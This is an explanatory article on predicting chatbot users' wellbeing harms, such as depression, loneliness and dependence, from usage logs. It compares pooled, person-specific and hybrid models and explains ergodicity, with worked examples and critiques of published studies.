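# Predicting wellbeing harm from chatbot usage logs: pooled models, person-specific models and individual differences

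## What does it mean to predict harm from chatbot logs?

Predicting harm from chatbot logs means estimating how a person is doing from a chatbot service's records of their use. These services include general assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika, which is built for friendship and romance. Some people become depressed, lonely or dependent while using them, and the company usually knows little about these people beyond its logs. A prediction model is a statistical rule that turns a log into an estimate, such as the probability that a user would score as depressed on a questionnaire. To build one, researchers collect logs and questionnaire answers from the same people and use software to find patterns that connect the two. They then test the model on people whose answers were not used to build it.

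Harm is hard to predict from chatbot logs because people can have different reasons for the same usage. One user spends three hours a day with a chatbot because she is writing a novel, another because he has nobody else to talk to. Psychologists have argued for decades about whether a rule learned from many people works despite such differences, or whether each person needs a separate model.

### What a usage log holds

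A usage log has up to three layers, and they differ a good deal in what a researcher can learn from them.

Telemetry records only activity, such as when a session began and ended, how many messages the user sent, how long they were, and whether the user typed or spoke. It can show that someone has started chatting at four in the morning, or that daily use has tripled since last month, but not why. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* notes that people with similar amounts of use may be chatting for casual enjoyment, for occasional reassurance, or as a central way of managing their emotions. Telemetry also covers only one product, so a user who moves to a rival chatbot looks the same as one who has stopped using chatbots.

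The text of the conversations contains far more information. A user may write that she can't sleep or wants to die. The text is also the only part of the log that records the chatbot's replies, which matter a great deal if researchers suspect that the chatbot made things worse. But the text may not describe the user's own state, because people also write fiction, play roles, paste in other people's messages and ask questions on a friend's behalf. Many unhappy people also use a chatbot for tasks like spreadsheets and never mention their mood.

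Companies and researchers can also use software to label each conversation, for example as "seeks emotional support" or "expresses affection for the chatbot". Labels are easy to count, and an analyst can work with them without reading anyone's messages. But the software's mistakes carry over into the labels. If a user starts by asking for help with a cover letter and is distressed by the end, the conversation may be labelled "writing help". And if a company replaces its labelling software in June, a jump in "distress" labels that month may be due entirely to the new software.

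Usage logs don't directly measure how users feel, so researchers have to ask them and link their answers to the logs. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of research on companion-like chatbots, describes one randomized trial that did this over several weeks. Heavy or emotionally expressive use was sometimes associated with more loneliness and reliance, while other patterns of use were associated with short-term relief. The review stresses how much the results varied with the user and the style of interaction.

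### The harms and the questionnaires that measure them

*Depressive symptoms* have the best-established measures. On the PHQ-9, people rate how often each of nine symptoms, such as low mood and poor sleep, has bothered them over the past two weeks, on a scale from 0 to 3. The PHQ-8 leaves out the ninth item, on thoughts of death or self-harm. A total of 10 or more on either version indicates at least moderate symptoms. The score is a screening result, and a clinician would want to interview the person before making a diagnosis.

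*Loneliness* is the painful sense of having less company or closeness than one wants. Researchers often measure it with the UCLA Loneliness Scale, on which people rate how often they feel left out or lack companionship.

*Emotional dependence* means feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. One measure is the eight-item AI Chatbot Dependence scale. A typical item, quoted in the review *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* (Vasiliu, 2026), is "If unable to use AI chatbots, I would feel anxious or uncomfortable".

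*Problematic use* is compulsive or excessive use that harms other parts of life. The eleven-item Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale was developed on a sample of 1,040 Taiwanese adults. The PUCAI-6 has six items, which cover preoccupation, loss of control, escape from moods, a need for increasing use, discomfort without it, and conflict with the rest of life.

Questionnaires are poorly suited to detecting *acute crisis*, an immediate danger that someone will hurt themselves. A crisis can come and go within hours, so a questionnaire about the past two weeks comes too late. The text of the messages is the most important evidence here, and researchers testing a model often treat a human reader's judgement of that text as the correct answer.

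*Delusion*, a false belief that a person holds against all evidence, is even harder to predict. According to *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, the direct evidence comes mostly from case reports and conceptual papers, including a case of new psychosis that followed immersive chatbot use. A handful of cases can alert clinicians to a danger, but they provide almost no data for training a prediction model.

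Measures of dependence and problematic use are much less well tested than the PHQ. Vasiliu counts at least seven instruments for problematic chatbot use, each supported by only a few studies. Prevalence estimates also vary. In a study of Chinese adolescents, 17% met the researchers' criterion for AI dependence at first and 24% did a semester later, while a survey of 248 undergraduates in Zimbabwe found "addictive patterns" in 33%. The studies differ in their populations, questions and cut-offs, so nobody can say how much of the gap is real.

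A deeper problem is that the questionnaires may not measure what a study set out to measure. Dagnino, Fante and colleagues (2026), in *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, reviewed 37 studies and found three different things under one name: compulsive use, handing one's thinking over to the machine, and emotional dependence. Six of the studies had set out to study emotional dependence. After reading the questionnaire items, the reviewers judged that only one of the six clearly measured it, while four used items about compulsive behaviour. One scale mixed "I find it difficult to stop using ChatGPT" with a statement about always preferring ChatGPT for finding information, which a contented, healthy user might endorse. Another study borrowed seven items from a scale for fast food addiction.

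*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* raises a similar worry, that self-made scales may confuse emotional dependence with practical dependence. A model learns to predict whatever its questionnaire measures, so one trained on a scale that gives high scores for heavy practical use will identify heavy practical users, possibly with great accuracy.

### Is dependence on a chatbot a disorder?

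Vasiliu points out that neither of the two main diagnostic manuals, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, lists any disorder of chatbot use. Both include gambling disorder. ICD-11 also includes gaming disorder, which DSM-5-TR lists as a condition that needs more study.

Those who think chatbot addiction is real start from what users report. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own addictive use, looking for causes, symptoms and distinct types. Users' reactions to losing a chatbot are also used as evidence. When Replika removed its erotic role-play, members of a user forum wrote of grief and anger, which Vasiliu likens to withdrawal. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss of companion AIs*, a systematic review, includes a Norwegian interview study of 25 Replika users, some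 of whom grieved when an update changed the companion they knew. These accounts show that separation can hurt, but they come from people who sought out a forum or were already attached, so they don't show how common the experience is. Grief is also not enough to establish addiction, since people grieve when friends move away.

Sceptics reply that researchers started with the idea of addiction and fitted chatbot use to it. Many scales adapt criteria written for smartphones or social media, and Vasiliu warns that this can be circular, because some people will score as addicted when the questions are modelled on addiction. Other critics whom Vasiliu cites speak of moral panic and find no convincing evidence of impaired control or damage to daily life.

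In late 2026, a team led by the psychologists Onour Impram and Attila Szabo published a critical review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* of 12 original studies of robots and chatbots. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, reports that they concluded people do form meaningful bonds with these systems, but the studies do not show either true attachment or a distinct behavioural addiction. In psychology, attachment means that a person wants to stay close to the figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers on separation. Liking a chatbot or using it every day does not by itself meet any of these criteria.

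The review has its own weaknesses. The records of its original database search no longer exist, the authors describe their 12 studies as a non-exhaustive set, and two of the 12 were preprints. Still, the review concludes only that there isn't enough evidence yet, and a few missed papers would probably not change that.

Researchers don't even agree on the order of severity. Vasiliu draws a pyramid with problematic use at the bottom, dependence above it and addiction at the top. Dolan argues that relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not automatically a disorder, and reserves "problematic use" for people who lose control or carry on despite real harm. "Problematic use" can therefore mean the mild end of the scale in one paper and the serious end in another. It is therefore sensible to look up the questionnaire behind any claim that a model "detects dependence".

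### Three tasks, one user

Even if the questionnaires were perfect, "predicting harm" could mean three different tasks. An invented user, Joan, helps distinguish them. She drives a night bus, gets home at one in the morning and chats with a chatbot for about forty minutes before she sleeps.

*Finding who is unwell.* In March Joan fills in the PHQ-8 and scores 11, which is above the cut-off. The model should pick her out from the other users. Researchers need one questionnaire and one stretch of log from each of many people. The task concerns between-person differences, meaning differences in people's usual levels, and it doesn't matter whether Joan has been at 11 for a week or for ten years.

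*Finding when one person gets worse.* Joan scores 11 in March and 11 in April. In May she scores 17, and her nightly chatbot use has risen from forty minutes to two hours. This departure from her own usual level is called a within-person change. To detect it, researchers must question the same people repeatedly, either with a questionnaire every few weeks or through experience sampling, in which people report their mood daily or several times a day. Checking whether someone is unwell and checking whether they are getting worse can give opposite answers. In April, Joan was unwell but no worse than in March. A man whose score rises from 2 to 8 is getting worse fast but is still below the cut-off.

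*Finding whom the chatbot is making worse.* Joan's sister died in late April. Perhaps grief lowered her mood and also led her to use the chatbot. Perhaps the long conversations cut into her sleep and replaced phone calls to friends, which deepened the slump. Or perhaps the chatbot is helping, and without it she would be at 20. Her log could look the same in all three cases.

The first possibility is worth taking seriously because distress draws people to chatbots. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI turned to it for emotional support or other mental health help, as did almost half of users with severe psychological distress. In the study of Chinese adolescents, anxiety and depression came before AI dependence, and the researchers found no effect in the other direction. Loneliness may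 be both a cause and an effect of chatbot use. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* summarizes a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found links in both directions.

Nobody can observe how Joan would have fared without the chatbot, so researchers compare groups instead. They randomly assign people to use a chatbot or not, or to use different versions, and compare the outcomes. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, including in how many people are bereaved. But it supports conclusions only about the effects of what the researchers assign. If participants choose how long to chat, a link between long use and low mood still doesn't show that one caused the other. A trial also estimates an average effect. To find out whom the chatbot harms, researchers need either a trial large enough to compare effects across kinds of people, or repeated periods with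 and without the chatbot for the same person.

### Pooled, person-specific and hybrid models

Imagine a very simple model that predicts a mood score from minutes of use:

predicted score = *a* + *b* × minutes

Here *a* is the score expected at zero minutes and *b* is how much each extra minute adds. The three kinds of model differ in whose data they use to estimate these two numbers.

A pooled model estimates one *a* and one *b* from everybody's data and applies them to everyone, so it can make predictions for a new user from the first day. But if late-night use is correlated with depression across the user base, a pooled model that includes the hour of use will predict a higher risk for Joan, who is up late because she drives a night bus.

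A person-specific model estimates *a* and *b* from Joan's data alone, so it can learn that using the chatbot at one in the morning is ordinary for her and using it for two hours is not. But Joan has to report her mood many times before the model is useful, and its estimates apply only to her.

A hybrid model starts with parameter values estimated from the whole group and adjusts them towards Joan's own as she gives more answers. It is still close to the pooled model after three answers, but close to a personal model by three hundred.

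The pooled *b* is guaranteed to be roughly right for each individual only under a strict condition called ergodicity, which people seldom meet.

### How researchers score a model

Say 100 users take the PHQ-8 and 20 of them score 10 or more. A model that has only their logs flags 30 people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-8 of 10 or more | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| PHQ-8 below 10 | 16 | 64 | 80 |
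| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Suppose a model screens 100 users, 20 of whom are affected. *Sensitivity* is the share of affected people whom the model flags (14 of 20, or 70%). *Specificity* is the share of unaffected people whom it does not flag (64 of 80, or 80%). *Accuracy* is the share of all users it classifies correctly, which is 78%. Accuracy is nearly useless here, because a model that flagged nobody would score 80%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who are affected (14 of 30, or 47%), and it drops sharply when the condition is rare.

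Most models produce a risk score, and someone then chooses the score at which to flag a user. Lowering that threshold catches more of the 20 affected users but also wrongly flags more of the 80 unaffected ones. *AUROC* measures how well the scores rank affected users above unaffected ones, without fixing a threshold. Pairing each affected user with each unaffected one gives 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs. If the affected user has the higher score in 1,280 of them, the AUROC is 0.80. This does not mean that the model is right about 80% of users. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

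When the model predicts the questionnaire score itself, researchers usually report *R²*, the share of the variation in scores that the model accounts for:

R² = 1 − (the model's squared errors, added up) ÷ (the squared errors from guessing the average for everyone, added up)

A model with an R² of 0 predicts no better than guessing the average, and R² can fall below 0 when the model is tested on new people. A small positive R² means only a slight improvement. If guessing the average typically misses by 5 points on the PHQ-8, a model with an R² of 0.10 still misses by about 4.7.

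R² can also be misleading when each person contributes many scores. A model may get a high R² just by predicting about 11 for Joan every week and about 2 for a cheerful neighbour, even if it misses every rise and fall in their scores. To test whether it detects when Joan gets worse, researchers have to subtract each person's average first and score the model on what remains.

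## Why can a pattern found across people be wrong for one person?

Fast typists make fewer mistakes than slow ones because they have had more practice, but a typist who speeds up makes more mistakes than she usually does. Someone who had only compared typists with each other might wrongly advise her to type faster to make fewer mistakes. This example comes from the psychologist Ellen Hamaker. Fisher, Medaglia and Jeronimus (2018), in *Lack of group-to-individual generalizability is a threat to human subjects research*, use it to explain the *ecological fallacy*, the mistake of applying a pattern found across a group to the people in it. Kurz (2019), in *Individuals are not small groups, II*, traces the idea to papers by the psychologist E. L. Thorndike in 1939 and the sociologist William Robinson in 1950. Kurz adds that applying the group pattern to individuals is a mistake even for the people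 whose data produced it.

A model trained on chat logs may learn that heavy users are more distressed than light users, and then treat one user's unusually long evening of chatting as a bad sign when it is a good sign for her.

### From Windelband to the 2004 manifesto

The terms for this debate come from the German philosopher Wilhelm Windelband, who in 1894 called sciences such as physics *nomothetic*, because they look for general laws, and called the study of single events and individual cases *idiographic*. Early psychologists saw no conflict between the two. According to Zuidersma, Riese and colleagues (2020), in *Single-Subject Research in Psychiatry*, they thought you had to find out what was true of one person, and then of another, before you could find out what was true of everybody. Lundh (2023) recounts in *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science*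 that before the First World War, nearly every study in the experimental journals attributed its results to particular people, by name, letter or initials.

Then the statisticians Karl Pearson and Ronald Fisher gave researchers tools for studying large groups. Zuidersma and colleagues compare the new approach to that of a farmer who wants to know what raises the yield of the whole field and doesn't care about any single lettuce. "Nomothetic" gradually came to mean research on group averages rather than on laws that hold for every case.

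The American psychologist Gordon Allport took up Windelband's terms in the 1930s and hoped that both kinds of research could coexist in the study of personality. But according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, psychologists who wanted their field to look scientific embraced the "nomothetic" label and came to see idiographic work as the enemy of science.

Earlier critics had complained that averages leave out the individual. In *A manifesto on psychology as idiographic science* (2004), the psychologist Peter Molenaar argued mathematically that results from comparing people carry over to individuals only under very strict conditions. Molenaar and Campbell later wrote in *The new person-specific paradigm in psychology* (2009) that such results cannot be applied to an individual "except on rare occasions".

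Phan, Modersitzki and colleagues warn that psychologists often confuse the nomothetic–idiographic distinction with others. For example, a researcher who follows 500 people for a month to learn how poor sleep usually affects mood is studying within-person change, but she is still looking for a general pattern.

### The two conditions for ergodicity

Molenaar's argument rests on ergodic theory, a branch of mathematics. Heino, Knittle and colleagues (2021), in *Studying Behaviour Change Mechanisms under Complexity*, explain the central idea with a spreadsheet of 100 people over 100 days. Each row holds one person's data for all 100 days, and each column holds everyone's data for one day. A process is ergodic if any row and any column give the same statistics, including the average, spread and correlations. Smoking is not ergodic. If it were, a survey in which 20% of people smoked would mean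 that everyone smokes for 20% of their life.

Molenaar (2015), in *On the Relation between Person-Oriented and Subject-Specific Approaches*, sets out two conditions, for processes whose values follow a bell curve:

- *The same dynamics in every person.* Everybody must obey exactly the same model, with the same average level, the same links between variables and the same carry-over from one day to the next.
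- *Stable statistics over time.* A person's average must stay constant, with no trends or cycles, and today must depend on yesterday in the same way throughout. Statisticians call this stationarity.

Mood fails the first condition because some people are gloomier than others for decades. *Ergodicity in psychology* (Hamaker and Schuurman, 2025) uses an invented study of drinking to show that this alone breaks ergodicity. Everyone in the study feels calmer by the same amount after a drink. But the people who drink more are also more anxious in general, so a survey on a single evening finds more anxiety among drinkers. People often differ in their reactions as well. Hamaker and Schuurman describe an example, based on a 1993 study of schoolchildren, in which some children tried harder when they felt in control of their work, while others relaxed.

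Mood isn't stable over time either. Zuidersma and colleagues present weekly symptom scores over three years for 267 people who were depressed at the outset. The average forms a smooth curve, but most people's symptoms rose and fell a good deal, so the curve describes hardly any of them.

Habits fail the second condition almost by definition, because people form and drop them. Heino and colleagues give the example of exercise, which varies with the day of the week and the season and declines with age. Chatbot use probably changes at least as much. A new user is still learning what the chatbot is good for, a student's use may rise before exams, and the company may replace the underlying model overnight. Hamaker and Schuurman accept that some processes are roughly stable over short periods, so a month of someone's ordinary life may come close enough to meeting the condition. But a harm detector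 is meant to catch changes such as the onset of depression, and a month in which that happens would not be stable enough.

### A worked example

In an invented example, Ana usually uses a chatbot for 10 minutes a day, Ben for 30 and Cleo for 60. Each reports their distress every evening on a scale from 0 to 10.

| User | Usual minutes | Usual distress | Distress after 10 minutes less than usual | Distress after 10 minutes more than usual |
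|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Ben | 30 | 4 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| Cleo | 60 | 7 | 7.5 | 6.5 |

Ben chats for 20 minutes more than Ana and is 2 points more distressed. Cleo chats for 30 minutes more than Ben and is 3 points more distressed. The between-person slope is +0.1 points per minute. But for each user, chatting for ten extra minutes is associated with half a point less distress, so the within-person slope is −0.05. This could happen if unhappy people use the chatbot more in general, but a long conversation cheers them up a little that day.

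Now suppose that an analyst puts all the days into one pile, without noting which day belongs to whom, and fits a single line. The slope of that line is a weighted average of the two:

pooled slope = λ × between-person slope + (1 − λ) × within-person slope

Here λ (lambda) is the between-person share of the variance in use. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the variance in minutes splits into two parts. One part comes from the differences between Ana's, Ben's and Cleo's averages, and it works out at 422. The other comes from each user's swings around his or her own average, which are 10 minutes either way, so it is 100. That makes λ = 422 ÷ 522, or about 0.8, and

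pooled slope = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × (−0.05) = 0.08 − 0.01 = +0.07

The formula follows from the definition of a slope, which is the covariance of minutes and distress (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of minutes. The covariance also splits into a between-person part and a within-person part, each equal to the slope at that level times the variance of minutes at that level. Adding the two parts and dividing by the total variance of minutes gives the weighted average.

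The result has the wrong sign for every user's day-to-day change. If Cleo chats for 80 minutes one evening instead of 60, the pooled model raises its estimate of her distress by 1.4 points, while she actually feels 1 point better. A bigger sample would not help, because a million users with the same two slopes and the same λ would give the same +0.07, only more precisely. Surveying each user on just one day would not help either, because some would be using the chatbot less than usual that day and others more, so the estimate would still mix the two slopes. With these slopes, the pooled line has the right sign for daily changes only if λ is below one third. A chatbot company can calculate λ from its telemetry alone, but to estimate the two slopes it also needs data on how people feel.

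### How much do real people differ?

Fisher and colleagues looked for this kind of mismatch in six existing data sets. In one, 78 people, 43 of them with an anxiety or depressive disorder, rated their symptoms four times a day for a month. Another contained heart recordings from 69 people. The other four covered mood. In one of these, 83 people with personality disorders reported daily. In two more, groups of just over 60 people about to start treatment in clinical trials reported ten times a day for six days. In the last, 535 Dutch volunteers filled in a diary three times a day for a month.

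The researchers calculated each correlation in two ways. (A correlation runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.) First they calculated it for each person, using that person's data over time. Then they calculated it across people for each occasion, using everybody's data from that occasion. The figures in brackets are standard deviations, which show how far the results typically differed from their average.

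| Pair of measures | Within one person (spread across persons) | Across people (spread across occasions) |
|---|---|---|
| Depressed mood and loss of pleasure | 0.47 (0.23) | 0.75 (0.07) |
| Depressed mood and worry | 0.40 (0.22) | 0.71 (0.08) |
| Fear and avoidance | 0.23 (0.23) | 0.46 (0.11) |
| Heart rate and its variation with breathing | −0.35 (0.22) | −0.39 (0.08) |
| Good and bad mood, personality disorders | 0.05 (0.23) | 0.01 (0.09) |
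| Good and bad mood, before drug trial | −0.33 (0.28) | −0.26 (0.07) |
| Good and bad mood, before mindfulness trial | −0.58 (0.21) | −0.50 (0.09) |
| Calm good and bad mood, Dutch diaries | −0.46 (0.21) | −0.66 (0.07) |
| Excited good and bad mood, Dutch diaries | −0.39 (0.22) | −0.43 (0.08) |

On average, the two methods agreed better than a reader of the manifesto might expect. Fisher and colleagues counted four close matches among the nine pairs, and none of the other five averages changed sign. The largest gaps are in the first three rows, which come from a sample that mixed patients with healthy volunteers. This mix probably widened the gaps, because patients score high on every symptom and healthy people score low.

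But individuals varied widely around the averages. The correlation between depressed mood and worry ranged from −0.11 in one person to 0.89 in another. For some people, fear and avoidance were unrelated, although a common treatment for phobias is based on the idea that avoidance keeps fear going.

The study's best-known claim is that variation was two to four times larger within individuals than within groups. The ratio is arithmetically correct, but it compares two different things. The spread across persons shows how much people differ from each other, while the spread across occasions shows how much the group's correlation changes when the same people answer on another day. A correlation based on 60 or 80 people will be fairly steady from day to day, so the more useful number is the spread across persons, which is a little over 0.2.

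Some of that spread must be chance. With about 130 reports per person, the estimate of a true correlation of 0.40 has a typical error of (1 − 0.40²) ÷ √130, or about 0.07. If everyone's true correlation between depressed mood and worry were 0.40, the spread would therefore be about 0.07 instead of 0.22. Removing the chance part gives √(0.22² − 0.07²), or about 0.21, so nearly all of this spread seems real. In the two groups awaiting treatment, people gave only 30 to 60 reports each, and by the same calculation between a sixth and a third of the variance is due to chance.

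This calculation is a little generous because it treats a person's reports as independent, and reports a few hours apart tend to be alike. Fisher and colleagues repeated their analysis after removing the carry-over from one report to the next, and the spread for mood and worry fell only from 0.22 to 0.21. It is harder to remove the noise that arises when a person's ratings barely vary, as when a healthy volunteer rates her worry near zero almost every day. People do seem to differ in how their feelings are related, but a study with a few dozen reports per person will exaggerate the differences.

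The best recent evidence that the average pattern within people can be the reverse of the pattern across people comes from brain imaging. *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control* (Mistry, Branigan and colleagues, 2026) studied over 4,000 children who had to press a button quickly but hold back when a stop signal appeared. Children who were slower to stop had less activity in several frontal and parietal brain areas than quicker children. But when a child was slower than usual on a trial, some of the same areas were more active. The two analyses used slightly different measures of brain activity, which may explain part of the reversal, and reactions within a second are very different from weeks of chatbot use. Still, the study shows that reversals like the one in the typing example occur in real data.

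### When pooled data still work for individuals

Adolf and Fried responded to the 2018 study in a letter, *Ergodicity is sufficient but not necessary for group-to-individual generalizability*. They accept that most psychological processes are not ergodic but deny that this makes group results useless. Ergodicity guarantees that a group result applies to individuals, but without it the result may still apply once researchers account for how people differ or change. Adolf and Fried call this conditional equivalence, and they describe a continuum from fully ergodic to thoroughly non-ergodic processes.

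Ana, Ben and Cleo are a convenient example because they differ only in their averages, which is enough to make their data non-ergodic. Once each user's own averages are subtracted, all three show the same pattern, with ten minutes above usual going with distress half a point below usual. A single slope fitted to everyone's adjusted data is −0.05, which is right for each of them. The first analyst was misled by failing to separate the users' averages from their daily changes, not by learning from many people at once.

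Researchers can estimate both slopes together with a multilevel model, which keeps track of which measurements belong to which person:

predicted distress = *a* + *B* × (user's average minutes) + *W* × (today's minutes − user's average minutes)

In the example, *a* is 1, the between-person slope *B* is 0.1 and the within-person slope *W* is −0.05. For Cleo's 80-minute evening, the model gives 1 + 6 − 1 = 6, which is correct.

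Real users would not all share the same *W*. A multilevel model can also let *W* vary from person to person, which makes it a hybrid model. Fisher and colleagues object that such a model still describes each person as a deviation from the group's estimate. Heino and colleagues add that it assumes the deviations follow a known distribution, usually a bell curve, and gives wrong results if they don't. Suppose that long conversations comfort two thirds of users and upset the rest. The average *W* might then be close to zero, which describes almost nobody, and a model that assumes a bell curve would pull its estimates for both groups towards that average. The model could still detect the two groups if each user gave many reports, but probably not if each gave only three or four.

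A separate model for each person can also be wrong, because people change over time. Heino and colleagues imagine 100 days of data in which two variables go up and down together for the first 50 days and move in opposite directions for the next 50. A model of that person over all 100 days might find no relationship, even though the variables were related throughout. *Idiographic Traits*, a review of research on individual personality, found that people's personalities have unique structures, but that these stay consistent over time for only some people. Of the two ways to violate Molenaar's conditions, differences between people are therefore a problem for pooled models, while change over time is a problem for both kinds. Researchers have to test both on the same data to find out which predicts better, because this can't be worked out from ergodic theory.

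Adolf and Fried also point out that randomized trials avoid some of this difficulty, because their result can be read as the effect on the average person if that effect is stable over time. But an average can hide people who got worse. In *Statements About the Pervasiveness of Behavior Require Data*, Speelman and McGann (2020) made up several sets of test scores, each for 50 people who took a test twice. The average gain was about 57 points in every set and was highly statistically significant. Everybody improved in one set, but six of the 50 people got worse in another. A chatbot trial that reported only the average effect could miss a similar minority.

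### Ranking people and tracking one person

Pooled models can still be used to find out who is unwell. Lundh, who criticizes psychology's reliance on group data, accepts that questions about how common a condition is, or what predicts it, need research on populations. To find its most distressed users, a company only has to rank them, and the between-person pattern is the right one for that. The misleading slope of +0.07 would still put Ana, Ben and Cleo in the correct order if the model used their average minutes over several weeks, but it might not if the model used a single day. When Ana has a busy day and Ben a quiet one, both chat for 20 minutes, and the model predicts the same distress for both, although Ben is 3 points more distressed.

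To detect when Cleo gets worse, a model needs an estimate of how changes in her own use relate to changes in her wellbeing. Comparing her average with Ana's and Ben's can't provide this, because her within-person slope could be −0.05, zero or +0.2 without changing any of the three averages. A study that reports a high AUROC for identifying depressed users has therefore not shown that its model would detect Cleo's decline.

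## Do person-specific models predict mood and stress better than pooled ones?

Several research teams have compared pooled and person-specific models, using data from phone sensors, app records, diaries and short written answers, not chatbot logs. Person-specific models often predict better, but much of their advantage comes from being fitted to each person's usual mood or stress level. When models are scored only on how well they distinguish a person's better days from their worse ones, the advantage shrinks, and in some studies the pooled model does better.

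### Depression scores and phone sensors

The best result for personal models comes from students in a treatment programme for depression and anxiety at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Personalized mood prediction from patterns of behavior collected with smartphones*, Balliu, Douglas and colleagues (2024) used an app to record the students' locations, screen use and calls. Every week or two, the students also took an online depression test that chose each question based on their previous answers and gave a score from 0 to 100. The 183 students in the analysis typically had 13 scores over nearly six months. The researchers computed 1,325 measures from the phone data, such as whether a student had slept less in the past week than in the past month.

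They trained three models on the first 70% of each student's record and tested them on the last 30%:

- a separate personal model for each student
- a pooled model with one baseline and one set of slopes for everybody
- a pooled model with personal baselines, in which students share the slopes but each has his or her own usual level

The researchers counted a model as successful for a student if its predictions had a positive, statistically significant correlation with that student's later scores. Of the 143 students with enough later data, the personal models succeeded for 79.0%, the pooled model for 58.7%, and the pooled model with personal baselines for 65.7%. Among students for whom the models succeeded, the typical R² was 47% for the personal models and 24% for the pooled one.

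A single set of slopes may have done poorly because the students differed in how their behavior related to depression. Dividing time among more places correlated with worse depression in one student (0.40) and milder depression in another (−0.59). With all students pooled, no measure had a correlation with depression above 0.07.

Still, the 79% should be discounted somewhat. The students took the test only about every ten days, so the researchers drew a smooth curve through each student's scores and had the models predict its daily values, which are easier to predict than real scores. When the researchers instead carried each score forward unchanged until the next test, the personal models' R² across all students fell from 66% to 37%. The daily values on a curve are also not independent, so one slow improvement can look like dozens of correct predictions. The researchers also counted a student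 as a success if the model worked for any of several versions of the curve.

Many students were improving during treatment, and the number of days since the start helped to predict mood for 63% of the students whom the personal models predicted well. Personal models can fit a separate rate of improvement for each student, while the pooled models had to use the same rate for everybody. Some of the personal models' advantage may therefore come from tracking each student's recovery over time, which doesn't require phone data.

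Balliu and colleagues checked this by building personal models that had only a baseline and the day number. Adding the phone data cut the typical error for a student from about 40% of the true score to between 13% and 19%. That is a large gain, but the comparison was lenient because a straight-line trend fitted to the first months can overshoot badly once a student stops improving. Predicting the student's recent average might have been more accurate than the trend. The phone data improved the personal models' R² across all students by only 7%.

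The personal models also remained more accurate when Balliu and colleagues predicted the actual test scores instead of the smoothed curves, so smoothing can't explain the whole advantage. But the researchers attribute a large part of it to better estimates of each student's baseline.

### Stress and app use

In *Smartphone-Tracked Digital Markers of Momentary Subjective Stress in College Students*, Aalbers, Hendrickson and colleagues (2023) asked 224 Dutch students to rate their stress five times a day for up to 60 days. Meanwhile, an app logged which other apps they used and for how long. The models predicted stress from the past hour of app use, sleep estimated from when the phone was idle, and the time and date. Before training the models, the researchers subtracted each student's average stress from that student's ratings, so the study tested whether the models could detect changes within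 a person.

The researchers tried three algorithms for each approach, which is why most of the results are ranges.

| | Pooled models | Personal models |
|---|---|---|
| Median correlation between predicted and reported stress | 0.15 to 0.19 | 0.00 to 0.09 |
| Students with a significant positive correlation | 51% to 55% | 14% to 23% |
| Median error, on a 7-point scale | 0.84 | 0.84 to 0.87 |
| Median error from guessing the student's own average | 0.83 | 0.83 |

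Phanord, Ruzic and colleagues (2026) cite this study in *Digital phenotyping of affect and stress in emerging adults* as evidence that personal models predict stress more accurately. The table does not clearly support this. The pooled models followed the students' ups and downs a little better, even though the researchers tested them on students who were not in the training data. Neither approach had a smaller typical error than a guess made without phone data.

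The share of students with a significant correlation understates how well the personal models predicted. The pooled models had about 200 ratings per student to predict, while the personal models had only the last fifth, or about 40. A correlation of 0.14 is significant with 200 ratings, but with 40 it must reach about 0.31. The last ratings may also be careless, because students are tired of the survey by then.

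Another of the study's figures makes the personal models look better than they were. For 80% of students, at least one of the three personal models had a smaller error than the student's own average, whereas the average beat all three pooled models for 89%. But nobody knows in advance which of the three algorithms will suit a given student, and individually the personal models beat the average for only 50%, 40% and 34% of students. The personal models were also compared with an average of the student's earlier ratings, while the pooled models were compared with an average of all the ratings, including the ones being predicted.

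### Drinking, eating and loneliness

Soyster, Ashlock and Fisher surveyed 33 students eight times a day for about two weeks and built pooled and personal models of their drinking and craving, in a paper subtitled "A demonstration of parallel utility". Ntekouli, Spanakis and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the data from 24 of these students in *Using Explainable Boosting Machine to Compare Idiographic and Nomothetic Approaches*, to predict whether a student would report a drink at the next survey. The median AUROC was about 0.80 for personal models and 0.76 for a pooled one.

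They also tried a hybrid, in which a pooled model first estimates how likely a drink was at each of a student's past surveys. A personal model then trains on those probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels, so it uses some of what the pooled model learned from other students. The hybrid's median AUROC was 0.79.

In a second data set, 57 overweight adults reported what they ate, and the models predicted whether the next food would be unhealthy. The personal models were only slightly better than chance, with a median AUROC of about 0.57. The pooled model improved on them by 14% on average and the hybrid by 17%. None of the differences in either data set was statistically significant, which isn't surprising with so few people. Whether the personal or pooled models did better changed with the outcome being predicted, even though the same team used the same method.

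Loneliness is closer to the harms people worry about with chatbots. Beck and Jackson (2022), in *Personalized Prediction of Behaviors and Experiences*, built personal models for American undergraduates who had each answered at least 40 surveys. The models predicted whether a student would report having felt lonely at the next survey, about four hours later. The mean AUROC was between 0.70 and 0.76, depending on the algorithm. The mean accuracy was 87%, but for a student who reports loneliness in one survey out of eight, always predicting "not lonely" would be about as accurate.

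These results are encouraging, but the study had no pooled model for comparison, so it can't show that personal models are better. Only about 51 of the 104 students had loneliness models, presumably because the others rarely or never reported feeling lonely. A typical student completed 57 surveys, and a quarter of these were held back for testing, so a typical model was tested on only about 14. The models also relied on students' own reports of their moods, thoughts and situations, which a chatbot's telemetry doesn't contain.

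### What a model earns by knowing only who someone is

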